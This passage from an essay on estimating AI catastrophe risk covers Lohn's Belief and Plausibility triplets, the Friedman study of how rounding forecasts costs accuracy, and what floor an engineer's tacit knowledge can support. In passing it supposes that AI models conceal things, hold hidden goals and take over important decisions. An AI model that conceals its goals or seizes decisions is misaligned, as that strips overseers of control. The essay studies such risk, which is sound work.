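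Belief in an outcome and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80% Belief in his guilt and none in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, her accusation is not evidence for either.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide her confidence into three parts that add up to 1. They are her certainty that there will be a catastrophe ($C$), her certainty that there will not ($N$), and her ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and Lohn calculates the probability as

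$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

| | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| An expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The expert with no ignorance thinks she knows everything relevant and considers a catastrophe unlikely. The other has almost no evidence either way, and for all she knows a catastrophe may be coming. A minister would want to know which expert was advising him, because more research could change the second expert's mind but not the first's.

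The difference between not knowing and being confident that no catastrophe will happen also matters when combining experts' advice. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they don't know about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%, higher than either expert's own. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief in one is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling the conflict between them.

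The formula for $p$ is the weakest part of the proposal. It ignores $I$, so slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], gives a probability of 100%. Another common method, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, gives the expert with almost total ignorance a probability of about 50%, not 25%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats it.

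The engineer may be no better at filling in a triplet than at giving one number. Anyone can fill one in for the die by counting sides, but the engineer cannot list her clues, let alone count the ones she hasn't seen, and she would have to choose two numbers instead of one. She might also need to choose them very precisely. If $C$ is 0.001, an $N$ of 0.001 gives 50%, an $N$ of 0.003 gives 25% and an $N$ of 0.009 gives 10%. Someone who can't tell 5% from 15% is unlikely to be that precise.

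Tacit knowledge also makes it hard to tell evidence from ignorance. A chick-sexer who cannot name the features she relies on might say she has hardly any evidence that a chick is male, even though she is right 98% of the time. She could correct that mistake by checking her record. The engineer has no such record for catastrophes, so she might report strong unspoken evidence as ignorance, or a vague mood as evidence.

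Lohn concedes much of this. He writes that the main difficulty in getting accurate probabilities from experts remains, and that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. He adds that they might instead be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether she is right. His main aim is to help people describe risks more clearly. The engineer can help with that because she can probably say in a sentence, without a triplet, whether she has seen a lot of evidence on both sides or very little on either.

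### What rounding loses

The strongest evidence against settling for something vaguer than a number comes from the forecasting tournaments. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example of vague wording. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good and approved the Bay of Pigs landing.

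Friedman and his colleagues tested whether precise numbers are worth having. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three bins, for example, which roughly correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 70% and one of 95% both become 83%. The average increases in error were:

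| | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

Rounding made people's forecasts consistently less accurate, which would not have happened if their exact figures had been arbitrary. The superforecasters lost the most accuracy, because their exact figures contained the most information. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives 1% to an event that does not happen, rounding the forecast to 7% makes the error about 50 times as large. The superforecasters' *median* loss with seven bins was 10%. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

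These forecasts were mostly subjective judgments about world politics, which many scholars had thought too complex for such precision. So the engineer cannot defend a vague answer just by saying that her subject is complicated. She also cannot defend it just by saying that the event is unique, since Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some writers consider every event unique in some way.

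But the results do not show that her own exact figure contains information. The people in the study made at least 25 forecasts a year on questions with definite answers, and the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show how much precision helps over several years. They could measure how much rounding reduced accuracy only because they knew the outcomes, and nobody can do the same for forecasts of extinction.

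Precise estimates are particularly hard to justify for low probabilities. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events, but the published figures support this only for the superforecasters, not for forecasters as a whole. When Friedman and his colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' average error rose by 86%. For all forecasters together, the average error rose by only 3%, the median error fell slightly, and rounding improved the results under the logarithmic score. Ordinary forecasters may therefore have lost little or nothing by having a 2% or 11% forecast rounded to 7%. If they could not reliably make such distinctions about events a few months away, the engineer should not assume that she can make them about the end of civilisation.

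Rounding a forecast also differs from giving a range. Rounding 15% to "unlikely" discards a figure that may be informative, but someone whose evidence supports only "between 5% and 40%" has no more exact figure to discard. The engineer can keep the advantages of a number by saying that she would choose 15% if she had to, but that her evidence does not rule out 5% or 40%. The Joint Chiefs could likewise have given Kennedy their 30% along with a range.

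### How large a claim the engineer can support

Her tacit knowledge best supports claims about direction, such as that this year's models are more dangerous than last year's because they conceal more.

Ruling out 1% requires more. On the generous assumptions used earlier, the probability of doom is 65% of $p_2$, the chance that AI takes over the most important decisions. To say that doom is more probable than 1%, she needs $p_2$ to be above

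$$\frac{0.01}{0.65} \approx 1.5\%$$

compared with the 23% or so that her 15% requires. Her transcripts support neither figure, but 1.5% is a much weaker assumption, and other people can help her argue for it in the open. They could point to the decisions that companies already leave to AI agents, or to the rewards for leaving them more. These arguments might persuade someone that $p_2$ is above 1.5% without helping him choose between 10% and 50%. Her floor would then rest partly on what she cannot say and partly on what anyone can check. It would not be enough to say that nobody has ruled out a takeover, because the same is true of countless disasters that will never happen.

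How much precision the minister needs depends on the policy he is considering. If requiring companies to test their models for hidden goals is justified whenever the risk is above 0.5%, he can act on her floor, provided he accepts the argument for it. Whether the true figure is 5% or 40% makes no difference. But if he thinks a ten-year ban on training larger models is justified only when the risk is above 20%, a range of 5% to 40% leaves his decision open, and nothing she has learned from the transcripts can settle it.
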